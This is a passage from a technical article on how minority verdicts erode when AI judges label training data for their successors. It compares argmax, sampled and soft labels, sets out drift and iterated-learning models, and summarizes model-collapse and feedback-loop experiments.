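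The two formulas use the soft label very differently. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the chatbot toward answer A on a 70–30 pair at different values of $\sigma(h)$, the preference for A that the chatbot's probabilities already imply.

| Current preference for A | Ordinary DPO | Conservative DPO | Geometric DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 70% | 0.30 | 0 | 0.17 |
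| 99% | 0.01 | −0.29 | 0.05 |

Conservative DPO pushes the chatbot toward a target of 70% and pushes it back if it overshoots. Geometric DPO starts with the same push but never reverses it, so it keeps pushing toward 100%, as ordinary DPO does. In geometric DPO, the soft label determines how much each pair counts. A 50–50 pair has a weight of zero, so it has no effect on training.

Furuta and colleagues trained PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, on labels from the larger PaLM 2-L. They read the token probabilities in both presentation orders and averaged them. In the popular preference datasets, they found that most of these soft labels were between 95% and 100%, where the three losses are nearly the same. They therefore created closer pairs by setting each dataset's winning answer against a new one from PaLM 2-L. They also built a dataset from Plasma Plan, a collection of plans for everyday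 tasks. PaLM 2-L then judged how often the trained chatbot's answers beat a reference answer:

| Task and reference answer | Ordinary DPO | Conservative DPO | Geometric DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries, against PaLM 2-L | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| Helpful dialogue, against PaLM 2-L | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Harmless dialogue, against PaLM 2-L | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Everyday plans, against PaLM 2-L | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
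| Everyday plans, against GPT-4 | 66.2% | 35.7% | 72.4% |

Geometric DPO won every time, and on the plans, conservative DPO did much worse than training on hard labels. PaLM 2-L both supplied the labels and judged the results, so the win rates measure how well each chatbot learned to match PaLM 2-L's preferences, and people might have ranked the chatbots differently.

Conservative DPO had the highest average accuracy of the three methods at a different task, predicting which of two answers the judge would prefer. All three did well on pairs like those in training, but ordinary DPO's accuracy fell from 94% to 62% when one of the answers came from GPT-4. Furuta and colleagues explain the contrast as a mismatch between the goals of matching the judge's preferences and producing good answers. A chatbot at a temperature of 0 produces only its most likely answer, so only that answer's quality matters.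 Training it to copy the judge's preferences faithfully can leave a mediocre answer as the most likely one if the training data contained many like it.

The next judge's job is to output the preference itself, which is the goal at which conservative DPO did well. A developer who trains it with the geometric loss after reading that this loss gives better results would teach it to report near-certainty on a 70–30 pair.

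## What repetition does to each kind of label

The effect of repetition is easiest to calculate for a student that copies its labels perfectly, giving each verdict the same share as the labels do. No real student does this, but the assumption separates the labels' effect from the student's. Suppose the first judge again rates the antidepressant answer 70% "acceptable" and 30% "harmful".

With argmax labels, the share of "harmful" falls from 30% to 0 in one round, when the student copies (1, 0). Switching to sampled or soft labels afterward doesn't bring the 30% back, because the student is now the judge and those labels are also (1, 0). Even if the student copies imperfectly and ends training at 97–3, its argmax label is still (1, 0), so the 3% isn't passed to the next student.

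With soft labels, the share stays at 30% no matter how many rounds the developer runs. Any error in the judge's probability also persists. If half of informed people would call the answer harmful, the judge's 30% is 20 percentage points too low in every round.

Argmax labels are also unstable near a tie. Riis (2026) discusses this in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, a mathematical study of models that learn from text published by other models. A learner trained with cross-entropy recovers the probabilities in its training text if it is flexible enough. If it then publishes by sampling, the next learner gets the same probabilities. If it always publishes its most likely continuation instead, small changes near a tie can switch the output. For a judge, retraining with a different random seed could turn 51–49 into 49–51, which would switch the argmax label from (1, 0) to (0, 1).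 Every later judge would inherit the switch.

A split between items can survive one argmax round and disappear in the next. Suppose the judge leans toward "acceptable" on 14 of 20 similar answers and "harmful" on the other 6. Its argmax labels preserve that split. But if the student trained on those labels can't tell the answers apart, it gives each one a 70% probability of "acceptable" and 30% of "harmful", so its own argmax labels are "acceptable" for all 20.

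### Sampling at temperatures other than 1

When a developer samples labels at a temperature $T$, the judge's gap between logits shrinks or grows by a factor of $1/T$ before the draw. With two verdicts, the gap equals the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the leading verdict. Given enough draws, a perfect student learns the new gap as its own, and the next round divides it by $T$ again. After $k$ rounds, the log-odds are

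$$L_k=\frac{L_0}{T^k}$$

For the antidepressant answer, $L_0$ is 0.85. The share of "harmful" then changes as follows:

| Temperature | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 15.5% | about 0 | about 0 |
| 0.8 | 25.7% | 7.0% | 0.04% |
| 0.95 | 29.1% | 25.1% | 19.5% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1.25 | 33.7% | 43.1% | 47.7% |

One round at a temperature of 0.8 lowers the minority's share by about four percentage points, so a developer who checks only one round may think the setting is harmless. But ten rounds at 0.8 have the same effect as one round at $0.8^{10}$, or about 0.11, which is nearly argmax. Small minorities disappear sooner. At 0.8, a 10% minority falls to 0.1% after five rounds, while a 45% minority still has 13% after ten.

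Temperatures above 1 also fail to protect minority judgments, because they move every item toward an even split, including items on which almost everyone agrees. An answer that the first judge rates 98–2 reaches 78–22 after five rounds at a temperature of 1.25 and about 60–40 after ten. A developer looking for contested items can then hardly distinguish it from the antidepressant answer.

The high temperatures that Hinton and colleagues used in distillation don't cause this flattening, because they set the same temperature for teacher and student during training. A perfect student trained this way has the same logit gaps as the teacher. Flattening would build up only if the developer raised the teacher's temperature and trained the student at 1.

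Majority voting can sharpen labels, as lowering the temperature can. In *Neutral Evolution*, a review of how speakers copy each other's words, Blythe (2011) explains that copying is neutral when people pick each variant in proportion to how often they have heard it. If the chance of picking a variant is a nonlinear function of its frequency, copying generally acts as selection, favoring some variants over others. Taking the majority of three votes is a nonlinear rule that turns a minority share $p$ into $3p^2-2p^3$, so a 30% share falls to 21.6%, 12.0%, 4.0% and 0.5% over four rounds. A developer who draws three votes per item at a temperature of 1 and stores the winner loses the minority label faster than one who stores single votes drawn at 0.8.

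Researchers have described similar compounding in models that generate text or images. *ForTIFAI* (2025) analyzes a model trained on its own samples when a bias makes them less varied than they should be. In its simple bell-curve example, the variance shrinks by a constant factor every round. It proposes offsetting the shrinkage with a loss that directs training toward tokens the model is less sure of. Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, retrained image generators on their own pictures. The guidance scale, which trades variety for fidelity much as temperature does, affected the speed of decline more than any other setting. Both high and low values did more damage than values in between.

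The correction is simpler for a judge's labels, because the developer knows the sampling temperature. A perfect student trained on labels sampled at temperature 0.8 returns to the 70–30 split when the developer runs it at 1.25.

### Drift at a temperature of 1

At a temperature of 1, sampling favors neither verdict, but a finite number of draws rarely comes out at exactly 70–30. Suppose a pool contains $n$ answers like the antidepressant one, and the student can't tell them apart. It gives each answer the share of "harmful" that it found in the $n$ labels, and the developer then draws the next $n$ labels from that share. If $p_t$ is the share after round $t$ and $K$ is the number of "harmful" labels in the next round, then

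$$K\sim\text{Binomial}(n,p_t),\qquad p_{t+1}=\frac{K}{n}$$

This is the Wright–Fisher model of population genetics, which Ewens (2006) explains in *Mathematical Population Genetics*. In that model, a population of fixed size forms each generation by copying genes at random from the previous one. A gene variant corresponds to a verdict, and the number of gene copies to $n$.

The expected share stays at 30% in every round, but the actual share drifts randomly. With 20 items, the share after the first round is typically about 10 percentage points above or below 30%. If it is 20%, the next round starts from 20%, and nothing in the process moves it back toward 30%.

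One measure of the remaining division is $2p(1-p)$, the chance that two labels drawn at random will differ. Its expected value falls by twice the variance of the new share, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[2p_{t+1}(1-p_{t+1})\big]=\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)\,2p_t(1-p_t)$$

For a 70–30 split, the measure starts at 0.42. With 20 items, it shrinks by 5% a round and reaches an expected 0.15 after 20 rounds. With 1,000 items, it would still be 0.41.

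Eventually all the labels in a group agree, and the judge has no way back. The average share over many such groups must still be 30%, so "harmful" takes over in 30% of them and dies out in the other 70%. Ewens gives an approximation for the average number of rounds until this happens:

$$\bar t\approx -2n\big[p\log p+(1-p)\log(1-p)\big]$$

For a 70–30 split, that is about $1.22n$ rounds, or about 24 for a group of 20 and 1,220 for a group of 1,000.

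Drift can be hard to see in a pool's totals. Suppose 1,000 items form 50 groups of 20, and each group drifts separately. In the end, about 35 groups will be entirely "acceptable" and 15 entirely "harmful", so the pool will still have close to 30% "harmful" labels. A developer who checks only the total would find nothing wrong, even though the judge's probabilities no longer show doubt about any item. To detect the change, the developer has to look at the probabilities for individual items, or compare them with the first judge's.

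Errors can take over in the same way. If a group of 20 labels contains one "harmful" that nobody would defend, the Wright–Fisher model gives that label a 1 in 20 chance of eventually becoming the only verdict. On average, it either disappears or takes over in about eight rounds.

#### Rare verdicts disappear first

A verdict with share $p$ is missing from all $n$ sampled labels with probability $(1-p)^n$. With 20 sampled labels, a verdict with a 5% share has a 36% chance of disappearing in the first round, while one with a 30% share has less than a 0.1% chance.

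Benati, Londei and colleagues (2025), in *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes*, give a formula for later rounds. When the share is small and the number of draws isn't, the probability that a verdict has disappeared by round $t$ is about

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{2np}{t}\right)$$

A 5% verdict among 200 similar items has about a 37% chance of disappearing within 20 rounds. The number of rounds needed to reach the same risk grows in proportion to the number of items, so it would take 200 rounds with 2,000 items.

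Benati and colleagues tested the theory on a small neural network that predicted the next state in a sequence of 30 possible states. They trained it on real sequences and then repeatedly retrained it on its own predictions, using 100,000 samples per round. In 100 runs of the experiment, the network first lost a state after an average of 311 rounds, and the spread of these times closely matched the formula. They conclude that in this setting the timing depended on sampling noise rather than on the network's design. This is good evidence for the mechanism, though the network is much simpler than a language model. The slow first loss also suggests that drift is a minor concern when the student learns each pattern from many thousands of labels.

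Riis proves that the Wright–Fisher equations hold exactly for a language model that uses only word frequencies and is retrained each generation entirely on its own samples. The sampling noise vanishes with infinite text. He also trained a model on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction to predict each word from the previous two, then retrained it on its own output for ten generations. Rare contexts disappeared, so the model fell back on shorter ones and its writing became more generic. Similarly, a judge's "harmful" verdict might remain common across the whole pool but disappear from one narrow kind of question.

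### More draws per item

In these formulas, $n$ is the number of labels that jointly determine the student's answer, which can be far smaller than the size of the dataset. If a student memorizes the one sampled label stored for each item, $n$ is 1 and the whole division disappears in one round, as it does with argmax labels. The only difference is that the remaining verdict is "harmful" on about 30% of the items.

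Drawing several labels per item and keeping them all raises $n$. The table shows the expected value of $2p(1-p)$ after 20 rounds, starting from a 70–30 split, when each new judge relabels every item.

| Draws per item in each round | 20 items that the student can't tell apart | One item that the student learns separately |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
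| Soft label | 0.42 | 0.42 |

As the number of draws grows, their average approaches the soft label and the drift disappears. The number of draws needed depends on how much the student generalizes. Ten draws per item nearly stop the drift if the student pools 20 similar items, but reduce it only slightly for an unusual item that the student learns separately. A minority judgment about an unusual item is therefore more exposed to drift than an equally large one about a common type of item.

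Keeping the labels from earlier rounds also raises $n$. *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026) reviews earlier research in which models trained on their own output avoided collapse when data accumulated over generations, but degraded slowly when each generation trained on a fixed-size sample of the accumulated data. Accumulation also prevents collapse in the calculation for labels. Suppose the developer adds 20 new labels each round to all the old ones, and the student copies the overall share. Each round then moves the share less than the one before, and the expected value of $2p(1-p)$ levels off at 0.39 instead of falling toward zero. The share can still settle a few points away from 30%, since the first batch of 20 has a lasting influence.

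### A student with leanings of its own

Every language model has tendencies from its earlier training that affect what it learns from a limited number of labels. A simple way to represent these tendencies is to have the student add a few imaginary labels to the real ones. If it adds one for each of the two verdicts and sees no "harmful" labels among 20 real ones, it still gives "harmful" a probability of 1/22, or 4.5%.

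In *Words as alleles*, Reali and Griffiths (2010) show that passing frequencies between learners of this kind is equivalent to the Wright–Fisher model. Blythe explains that the imaginary labels have the same effect as mutation in genetics. A lost verdict can now return, so both verdicts can coexist indefinitely. But the expected share now moves from 30% toward 50%. With one imaginary label for each verdict and 20 real ones, it reaches 47% after 20 rounds.

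A student with an uneven tendency pulls the share in another direction. Suppose its earlier training counts for two imaginary labels in total, of which 10% are "harmful". Then the expected share after each round is

$$p_{t+1}=\frac{20\,p_t+0.2}{22}$$

The share falls from 30% to 18% after ten rounds and 13% after twenty, and it approaches 10%. Soft labels don't prevent this. If the student gives 20 soft labels the same weight as 20 sampled ones, the share follows the same formula without the random variation. A perfect student would keep the share at 30% forever, so whether it stays there depends on the student as well as the label.

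#### Learners who sample a hypothesis

Griffiths and Kalish (2007) proved a much more general result in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*. They studied iterated learning, in which each person learns a language from someone who learned it the same way. A learner starts with a prior $P(h)$, the probability it gives each hypothesis $h$ before seeing any data. It receives data $d$ from its predecessor and uses Bayes' rule to calculate the posterior probabilities,

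$$P(h\mid d)=\frac{P(d\mid h)\,P(h)}{P(d)}$$

It then chooses one hypothesis and uses it to produce data for the next learner.

If learners choose by sampling from the posterior, the chain converges to the prior, whatever the first data were. To see why the prior is a resting point, suppose that a learner's chance of holding each hypothesis already equals $P(h)$. The data it produces then have the probability $P(d)$ that the next learner expects, and the next learner chooses $h$ with probability

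$$\sum_d P(h\mid d)\,P(d)=\sum_d P(d\mid h)\,P(h)=P(h)$$

The chain converges to this stationary distribution wherever it starts, provided that learners can move between all the hypotheses and the chain doesn't cycle. Intuitively, the first data enter the chain only once, while the prior affects every learner.

For a chain of judges, the result means that sampling does not necessarily preserve the original split in human votes. The first judge might learn a 70–30 split from real votes, but later judges could converge on whatever split their shared starting point favors. Adding fresh human labels in each round would change the outcome because the chain would no longer depend only on its own output.

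#### Learners who take the likeliest hypothesis

Griffiths and Kalish also considered learners who choose the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability. An example adapted from their two-language case shows how much the results can differ. Suppose a learner can be lenient, calling a certain kind of answer acceptable, or strict, calling it harmful. The prior is 60% lenient and 40% strict. Each learner sees one label from its predecessor. The noise is the probability that this label is the opposite of what the predecessor's hypothesis implies.

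At 10% noise, a learner who sees "acceptable" calculates the probability of "lenient" as

$$\frac{0.9\times0.6}{0.9\times0.6+0.1\times0.4}=93\%$$

After seeing "harmful", the learner gives the lenient hypothesis a probability of 14%. A learner that always picks the most likely hypothesis becomes lenient after "acceptable" and strict after "harmful", so it differs from its predecessor only when noise has flipped the label. Noise flips either label 10% of the time, so over many chains half the learners end up lenient and half strict.

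At 45% noise, the label provides very little information. The probability of "lenient" is 65% after "acceptable" and still 55% after "harmful". A learner that picks the most likely hypothesis therefore always picks "lenient", and the chain is 100% lenient after one generation.

Among learners who sample, 60% end up lenient and 40% strict at both 10% and 45% noise. At 10% noise, a lenient learner has a strict successor 14.8% of the time, and a strict learner has a lenient one 22.2% of the time. Changes in the two directions are equally frequent when 60% of learners are lenient. At 45% noise, the rates are 39.6% and 59.4%, which have the same 2:3 ratio and so produce the same split.

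Griffiths and Kalish also allow for labels that fit both hypotheses equally well, such as labels on items that lenient and strict judges would treat alike. The last row below is for the case where half the labels are like this.

| What each learner sees | Sampling learners end at | Likeliest-hypothesis learners end at |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One label, 10% noise | 60/40 | 50/50 |
| One label, 45% noise | 60/40 | 100/0 |
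| One label, 10% noise, uninformative half the time | 60/40 | 92/8 |

None of these results depends on the people who produced the first label. If 30% of them were lenient and 70% strict, sampling learners at 10% noise would be 41% lenient after one generation and 57% after five, so the lenient minority would have become the majority.

For learners who choose the most likely hypothesis, the strength of the prior often doesn't matter either. At 10% noise, they end at 50/50 whether the prior is 60/40 or 85/15. The prior affects the result only when it is strong enough, relative to the noise, to override a contrary label.

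In *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths found that such learners can turn a weak preference into a strong one. They modeled languages that assign each of four meanings to one of four classes. A language is fully regular if all four meanings share a class. The prior favored regularity only slightly, giving the four fully regular languages a combined probability of 2.3%. With 5% noise, their long-run share was 58% when each generation learned from ten examples and 84% when it learned from three.

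In a 2007 paper with the same title, the three researchers also varied the strength of the prior. According to Kirby's summary in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* (2017), the learners needed some preference for regularity, but its strength had no effect on the final languages. Fewer examples made the languages more regular. By analogy, a judge with a slight preference for a fallback label such as "Neutral" could come to use it almost everywhere after enough rounds, especially if each student trained on few labels.

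#### How many rounds it takes

These are long-run results, and most developers will run only a few rounds. Convergence is much slower when the labels are more informative. For sampling learners with a 60/40 prior and 10% noise, the influence of the starting point halves every 1.5 generations if each learner sees one label. Halving takes 6.3 generations with three labels and about 330 with ten. A developer who trains on thousands of clear labels therefore has little reason to worry that the prior will reverse a plain majority within five rounds.

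A student can learn which verdict leads more easily than it can learn the size of the minority. A judge that gives "harmful" a 30% probability will produce about 6 "harmful" labels in 20, and one that gives it 40% will produce about 8. Both counts vary by about 2 between sets of draws, so 20 labels can hardly distinguish the two judges, and the student's prior has more influence on its estimate. The prior is therefore likely to change the split on a contested item long before it changes the verdict on a clear one.

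### Choosing a hypothesis and choosing a label

Griffiths and Kalish define a learning step, in which a learner goes from data to a hypothesis, and a production step, in which it goes from the hypothesis to new data. In relabeling, training the student is the learning step, and turning its probabilities into labels is the production step. Their sampling learners and likeliest-hypothesis learners differ only in the learning step, and in the examples above both produce labels in the same noisy way. The choice between sampled and argmax labels is made in the production step, so it is not equivalent to the choice between their two kinds of learner.

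*Evolution and impact of bias in human and machine learning algorithm interaction* compares a learner's hypothesis to a trained model. Ordinary training searches for one set of weights that fits the labels well, rather than sampling from all the sets that might explain them. Griffiths and Kalish note that training a neural network by gradient descent can be interpreted as choosing the most likely hypothesis. A student trained in the usual way on sampled labels may therefore be closer to their learners that choose the most likely hypothesis, even though it samples its own labels afterward. If so, convergence to the prior isn't guaranteed, and the outcome also depends on the noise and the number of labels.

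The proof for sampling learners also assumes that each learner correctly models how its predecessor produced the data. Training with cross-entropy treats every label as a draw at a temperature of 1, which is wrong for argmax labels. If 20 similar items are all labeled "acceptable", the training treats this as strong evidence that the previous judge's probability for "acceptable" was close to 100%, when it may have been 51% for each item. A learner that correctly modeled the labels as argmax would infer only that the probability was above 50%.

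Argmax labels also remove the noise that lets a chain move between hypotheses. In Griffiths and Kalish's example, if there is no noise and the two hypotheses never agree, each learner adopts its predecessor's hypothesis, so the first learner's choice lasts forever and the prior has no further influence. A judge whose student fits argmax labels closely can get stuck in the same way.

The closest counterpart to the prior is everything that shapes the student apart from the labels, including its pretraining, design and training settings. Griffiths and Kalish define the prior just as broadly, as anything that makes a hypothesis easier or harder to adopt, such as data from other domains. Their proof assumes that every learner has the same prior. This is a reasonable approximation if each student starts from the same base model, but not if each new judge continues from the weights of the last one.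 The starting point then changes every round and reflects the effects of earlier labels. A minority judgment that has disappeared from the labels could persist for a while in the weights, or the same bias could build up as the student trains on it repeatedly.

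## Experiments in which models label data for their successors

The calculations so far assume students that copy their labels perfectly or follow Bayes' rule. Real students do neither exactly, so the loop also needs to be tested with trained models. Taori and Hashimoto (2022) made an early direct comparison of sampling and argmax-style output over repeated rounds in *Data Feedback Loops*. They were concerned with internet data rather than AI judges. For example, people post photographs with tags that a model suggested, and the next model trains on those tags.

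### A loop with some human labels

In their loop, the first model trains on $n_0$ examples that people labeled. Each later round adds $m$ new examples with human labels and $k$ new examples with labels from the latest model. A new model then trains on all the data collected so far. This loop should lose minority judgments more slowly than a pure relabeling loop, because old labels stay in the dataset and each round adds new human labels.

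Suppose a dataset contains photographs of women who work in healthcare. Nothing in them shows whether a woman is a doctor or a nurse, and two thirds of the labels are "nurse". The most accurate classifier labels every photograph "nurse". A classifier that samples its labels chooses "nurse" two thirds of the time, so the mix in the dataset stays the same.

The human labels limit how much the argmax classifier skews the dataset. If $m=k$, half of each new batch has human labels, which are 67% "nurse", and the other half has classifier labels, which are all "nurse", so the batch is 83% "nurse" overall. The dataset approaches that mix and stays there. The classifier still never labels anyone a doctor, even though 17% of the training labels remain "doctor".

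Taori and Hashimoto call a training procedure consistently calibrated if its models give each verdict about as often as it appears in their training labels. The calibration error is measured on a statistic the developer picks, such as the share of "nurse" labels. It is at most $\delta$ if, on average over training runs, the statistic differs by no more than $\delta$ between the training labels and the labels the trained model gives to items of the same kind. This bound must hold for every possible labeling of those items, because the labels change during the loop. In the nurse example, perfect sampling has an error of zero, while argmax has an error of 33 percentage points at the original mix and would have an error of 49 points at a mix of 51 to 49.

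They prove that the model's share then stays close to the original human share, however many rounds the developer runs:

$$\text{distance from the human share}\le\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

With equal numbers of human and model labels, the limit is $2\delta$. If a judge has a calibration error of 3 points and people call 30% of a group of answers harmful, the average share that the judge calls harmful stays between 24% and 36%. When models supply 80% of the new labels, the limit rises to $5\delta$, or 15 points. Without any human labels, the formula gives no limit.

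To see where the formula comes from, let $b$ be the distance between the training data and the human share. A model trained on that data is off by at most $b+\delta$. In the next batch, the $m$ human labels have no error and the $k$ model labels have an error of up to $b+\delta$. The dataset stops getting worse when the batch's average error equals $b$:

$$\frac{k(b+\delta)}{m+k}=b,\qquad\text{so}\qquad b=\frac{k}{m}\,\delta$$

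The model trained on this data adds another $\delta$, which gives the bound.

The bound applies to an average over training runs, so a single run can drift further. It also limits drift in a share, such as the share of answers labeled "harmful", rather than in the labels of individual answers. A judge could therefore move all its "harmful" labels to different answers and still have a calibration error of zero.

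### Dogs, cooks and quotation marks

Taori and Hashimoto tested the theory on three kinds of data. The first was CIFAR-5m, a collection of small synthetic pictures in ten categories, which they rebalanced so that half the pictures were dogs. They started with 50,000 labels and added 5,000 per round for 90 rounds. The share of pictures that the classifier labeled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points when models supplied 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when they supplied half. Accuracy improved in both cases because the dataset had grown tenfold.

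One likely reason for the stability, even though these classifiers always gave their top answer, is that few of the pictures are hard to classify. The network gets 94% of pictures right on the original CIFAR-10 dataset. The share of dogs rose more when each new model trained on a random 50,000 examples instead of the whole growing dataset.

The results were much worse on imSitu, a dataset of photographs of activities with labels for the people and objects involved. The team followed activities in which 60–80% of the people were labeled "female", about 70% overall. The first model predicted "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, this rose to 97% when models supplied 80% of the new labels and 95% when they supplied half. The minority also shrank in activities where only 20–40% of the labels were "female", with the predicted female share falling below 10%.

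On imSitu, the first model caused most of the shift, moving the share by 20 points before any feedback. The later rounds added 5 to 7 points. With $m=k$, an error of 20 points makes the theorem's upper limit 110%, which rules nothing out. The researchers had also discarded information before the loop began by reducing the human annotations of each image to a majority label.

The third experiment compared sampling with an argmax-style method. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to complete sentences from a dataset with many toxic examples. One version used nucleus sampling, which draws each token at random from the most likely tokens that together have 90% of the probability. The other used beam search, which tracks ten candidate completions and returns the most probable one it finds. Each round added 4,000 model completions and 1,000 human ones.

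A separate classifier rated 23% of the human completions as toxic, but only 14.5% of those from the first models. After 13 rounds, the rate was still 14.5% with sampling but had fallen to 11.5% with beam search. Beam search thus moved a minority feature of the data further from its human rate, although less toxicity may be welcome.

The difference was clearer for repetitive text, which the team measured by counting quotation marks. The average number per completion rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. The beam search result was above the theorem's limit, but that limit was only approximate because the researchers estimated $\delta$ from the first model and its true value could be larger.

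### Top answers that behave like samples

A model can preserve the mix of labels even when the developer takes its top answer, if it has fitted its training labels exactly. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, trained an image classifier to tell animals from objects after changing the label of a random 30% of the cats to "object". The most accurate answer for a new cat is "animal", since 70% of cats have that label. But a network trained to zero error on its training labels called roughly 30% of new cats objects, and its answers for other animals hardly changed. In a related test with two CIFAR-10 categories, the share of wrong answers rose steadily with the share of wrong labels, whereas a rule that always chose the more common label would have switched suddenly.

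A nearest-neighbor classifier shows how this can happen. It gives each new picture the label of the most similar training picture. If 30% of the training cats are labeled "object", a new cat has about a 30% chance of most closely resembling one of them and getting that label. The randomness in the training labels therefore has the same effect as a random draw at prediction time, though the classifier makes no such draw. Nakkiran and Bansal prove this for nearest-neighbor classifiers under mild assumptions. They conjecture that it also holds for neural networks and support the conjecture with experiments.

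The effect depends on how the model learned:

- The model has to recognize the relevant group. A simpler network that couldn't reliably tell cats from dogs didn't confine the errors to cats.
- It also has to fit the random labels. When the researchers stopped training early, the network hadn't yet learned that 30% of its training cats were "objects", and it didn't reproduce the error on new ones.
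- Combining models by vote removes the effect. If each of many separately trained models calls a cat an object 30% of the time, the majority almost always says "animal".

A panel of AI judges that votes on each item can therefore behave like an argmax judge even if every member behaves like a sampler.

For a judge, the same mechanism would preserve the total for each label across a pool, but not how probability is split between the labels on each item. A student that has memorized its sampled labels may still give "harmful" as its top verdict on 30% of new answers, but its soft labels would hardly differ from its argmax labels.

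Taori and Hashimoto used the effect to stabilize beam search by overfitting GPT-2, training it for five times as many epochs at a higher learning rate. After 13 rounds, the average number of quotation marks was 0.8, compared with 5.7 for ordinary beam search and 0.6 for sampling. The overfitted model was 1.4 times as repetitive as the first model in its chain, compared with 2.3 times for ordinary beam search.

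Overfitting raised the model's perplexity, which measures how poorly it predicts new text, from 32 to 599. A quarter of the five-token sequences in its output appeared in its training data, compared with 2% for sampling. The experiment supports the explanation, but a developer who can sample has little reason to overfit a judge instead.

### Generations of language models

More recent experiments repeat the loop with language models, but pass on text rather than labels. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) trained LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B over ten generations. Each generation started from the same base model and learned from 50,000 passages written by the previous one.

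Rare forms disappeared first. The researchers tracked 50 sentence constructions, grouped them by frequency, and used entropy to measure the variety within each group. In LLaMA-2's text, the rarest quarter kept 32% of its original entropy after ten generations, while the most common quarter kept 88%. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, lasted 4.2 generations on average, and basic grammatical ones lasted 8.7. Irregular verb forms became 43% less common. Rare ones became regular by the third generation, with "wringed" replacing "wrung", but "went" survived much longer.

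These models sampled at a temperature of 0.8, so both sharpening and drift contributed to the losses. The team reduced the decline in irregular forms from 43% to 15% by keeping only the 70% of passages that a larger model scored highest on tests of how well they conveyed information. This remedy is hard to apply to contested judgments, because no test can establish which verdict is correct.

In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) compared the effects of different ways of choosing tokens. They repeatedly trained GPT-2 and the newer SmolLM2 on their own continuations of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity on human text began at about 29 for GPT-2 and 13 for SmolLM2. The table shows the results after nine rounds, including a diversity score. Human text scored 89 for diversity.

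| How the model chose tokens | GPT-2 perplexity | SmolLM2 perplexity | GPT-2 diversity | SmolLM2 diversity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most likely token | 82.7 | 90.2 | 1 | 3 |
| Beam search | 78.1 | 88.9 | 11 | 3 |
| Sampling, temperature 0.9 | 44.6 | 23.7 | 25 | 24 |
| Sampling from the top 50 tokens | 48.4 | 19.0 | 70 | 57 |
| Nucleus sampling (95%) | 49.0 | 21.8 | 87 | 47 |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 58.6 | 14.8 | 100 | 92 |

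Always taking the most likely token worsened both models' perplexity the most. Text sampled at a temperature of 0.9 was nearly as varied as human writing in the first round, but its diversity score had fallen by about 70% after nine rounds. By the formula for repeated sharpening, nine rounds at 0.9 would reduce a 30% minority verdict to about 10%.

Sampling at a temperature of 1 was best for SmolLM2, but for GPT-2 it gave the highest perplexity of the four sampling methods. GPT-2's final text was diverse but little like human writing. A plausible explanation is that GPT-2 gives too much probability to bad tokens, and unrestricted sampling passes on those mistakes along with legitimate variety.

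Errors also build up differently in text and in verdicts. These models wrote 256 tokens at a time, and one bad choice affected every token after it. A one-word verdict has no later tokens to affect, so the number of rounds in these experiments is a poor guide to how long a minority verdict will last.

#### Does a bias keep growing?

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) had Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, complete professional biographies, then trained it on its own completions for five rounds. After each round, the model chose between two possible occupations for biographies that people had written. The researchers measured how much its success rate differed between men and women in the same occupation.

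When each model continued from the previous one's weights, this gap score rose from 13.2 to 19.4. Perplexity fell from 16.1 to 10.6, but the researchers measured it on each round's own training data, so the drop may only mean that the text had become easier to predict, rather than that the models had improved.

When each round restarted from the original model, the gap scores were 17.5, 17.4, 14.2, 18.3 and 17.9. Most of the increase came in the first round, with no clear trend afterward. In another version, where the model wrote new biographies from a few examples and continued from its own weights, the score peaked at 18.8 in the second round and ended at 13.5. By then the model's score on MMLU, a knowledge test with four choices per question, had fallen to 24.6%, about chance. The study provides better evidence for an early jump in bias than for steady growth.

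*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about traits that researchers deliberately give a model. In most of its settings, repeated fine-tuning left the trait's strength unchanged or reduced it. The trait sometimes grew stronger, but the text got worse overall when it did, and the growth usually disappeared with a different random seed. The paper treats direct preference optimization separately because that method keeps training the model to act more like its predecessor and less like the original. In contrast, *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites work in which political bias increased over repeated cycles even when the researchers prevented a general collapse.

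### From text to judgments

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, had a model pass on something closer to a judgment. They told GPT-4 how many of ten coin tosses had come up heads and asked it to predict how many of the next 100 would. They then simulated ten new tosses with the predicted share as the chance of heads, put the result in the next prompt, and repeated this 12 times. They ran 100 chains, which began with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads. By the end, most estimates were near 0% or 100%.

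Zhu and Griffiths interpret this as GPT-4's prior, and it resembles the pattern in similar experiments with people. But a model that only repeated the observed share would produce much the same pattern through drift, since 12 rounds of ten tosses remove about 72% of the expected division. Cui and Yu found that GPT-4o-mini repeated the observed share in coin tosses. Under either explanation, a developer who shows each judge ten of its predecessor's votes and asks for a new estimate should expect many minorities to vanish within a dozen rounds. These chains involved no training, so they don't show how fast a fine-tuned judge would change.

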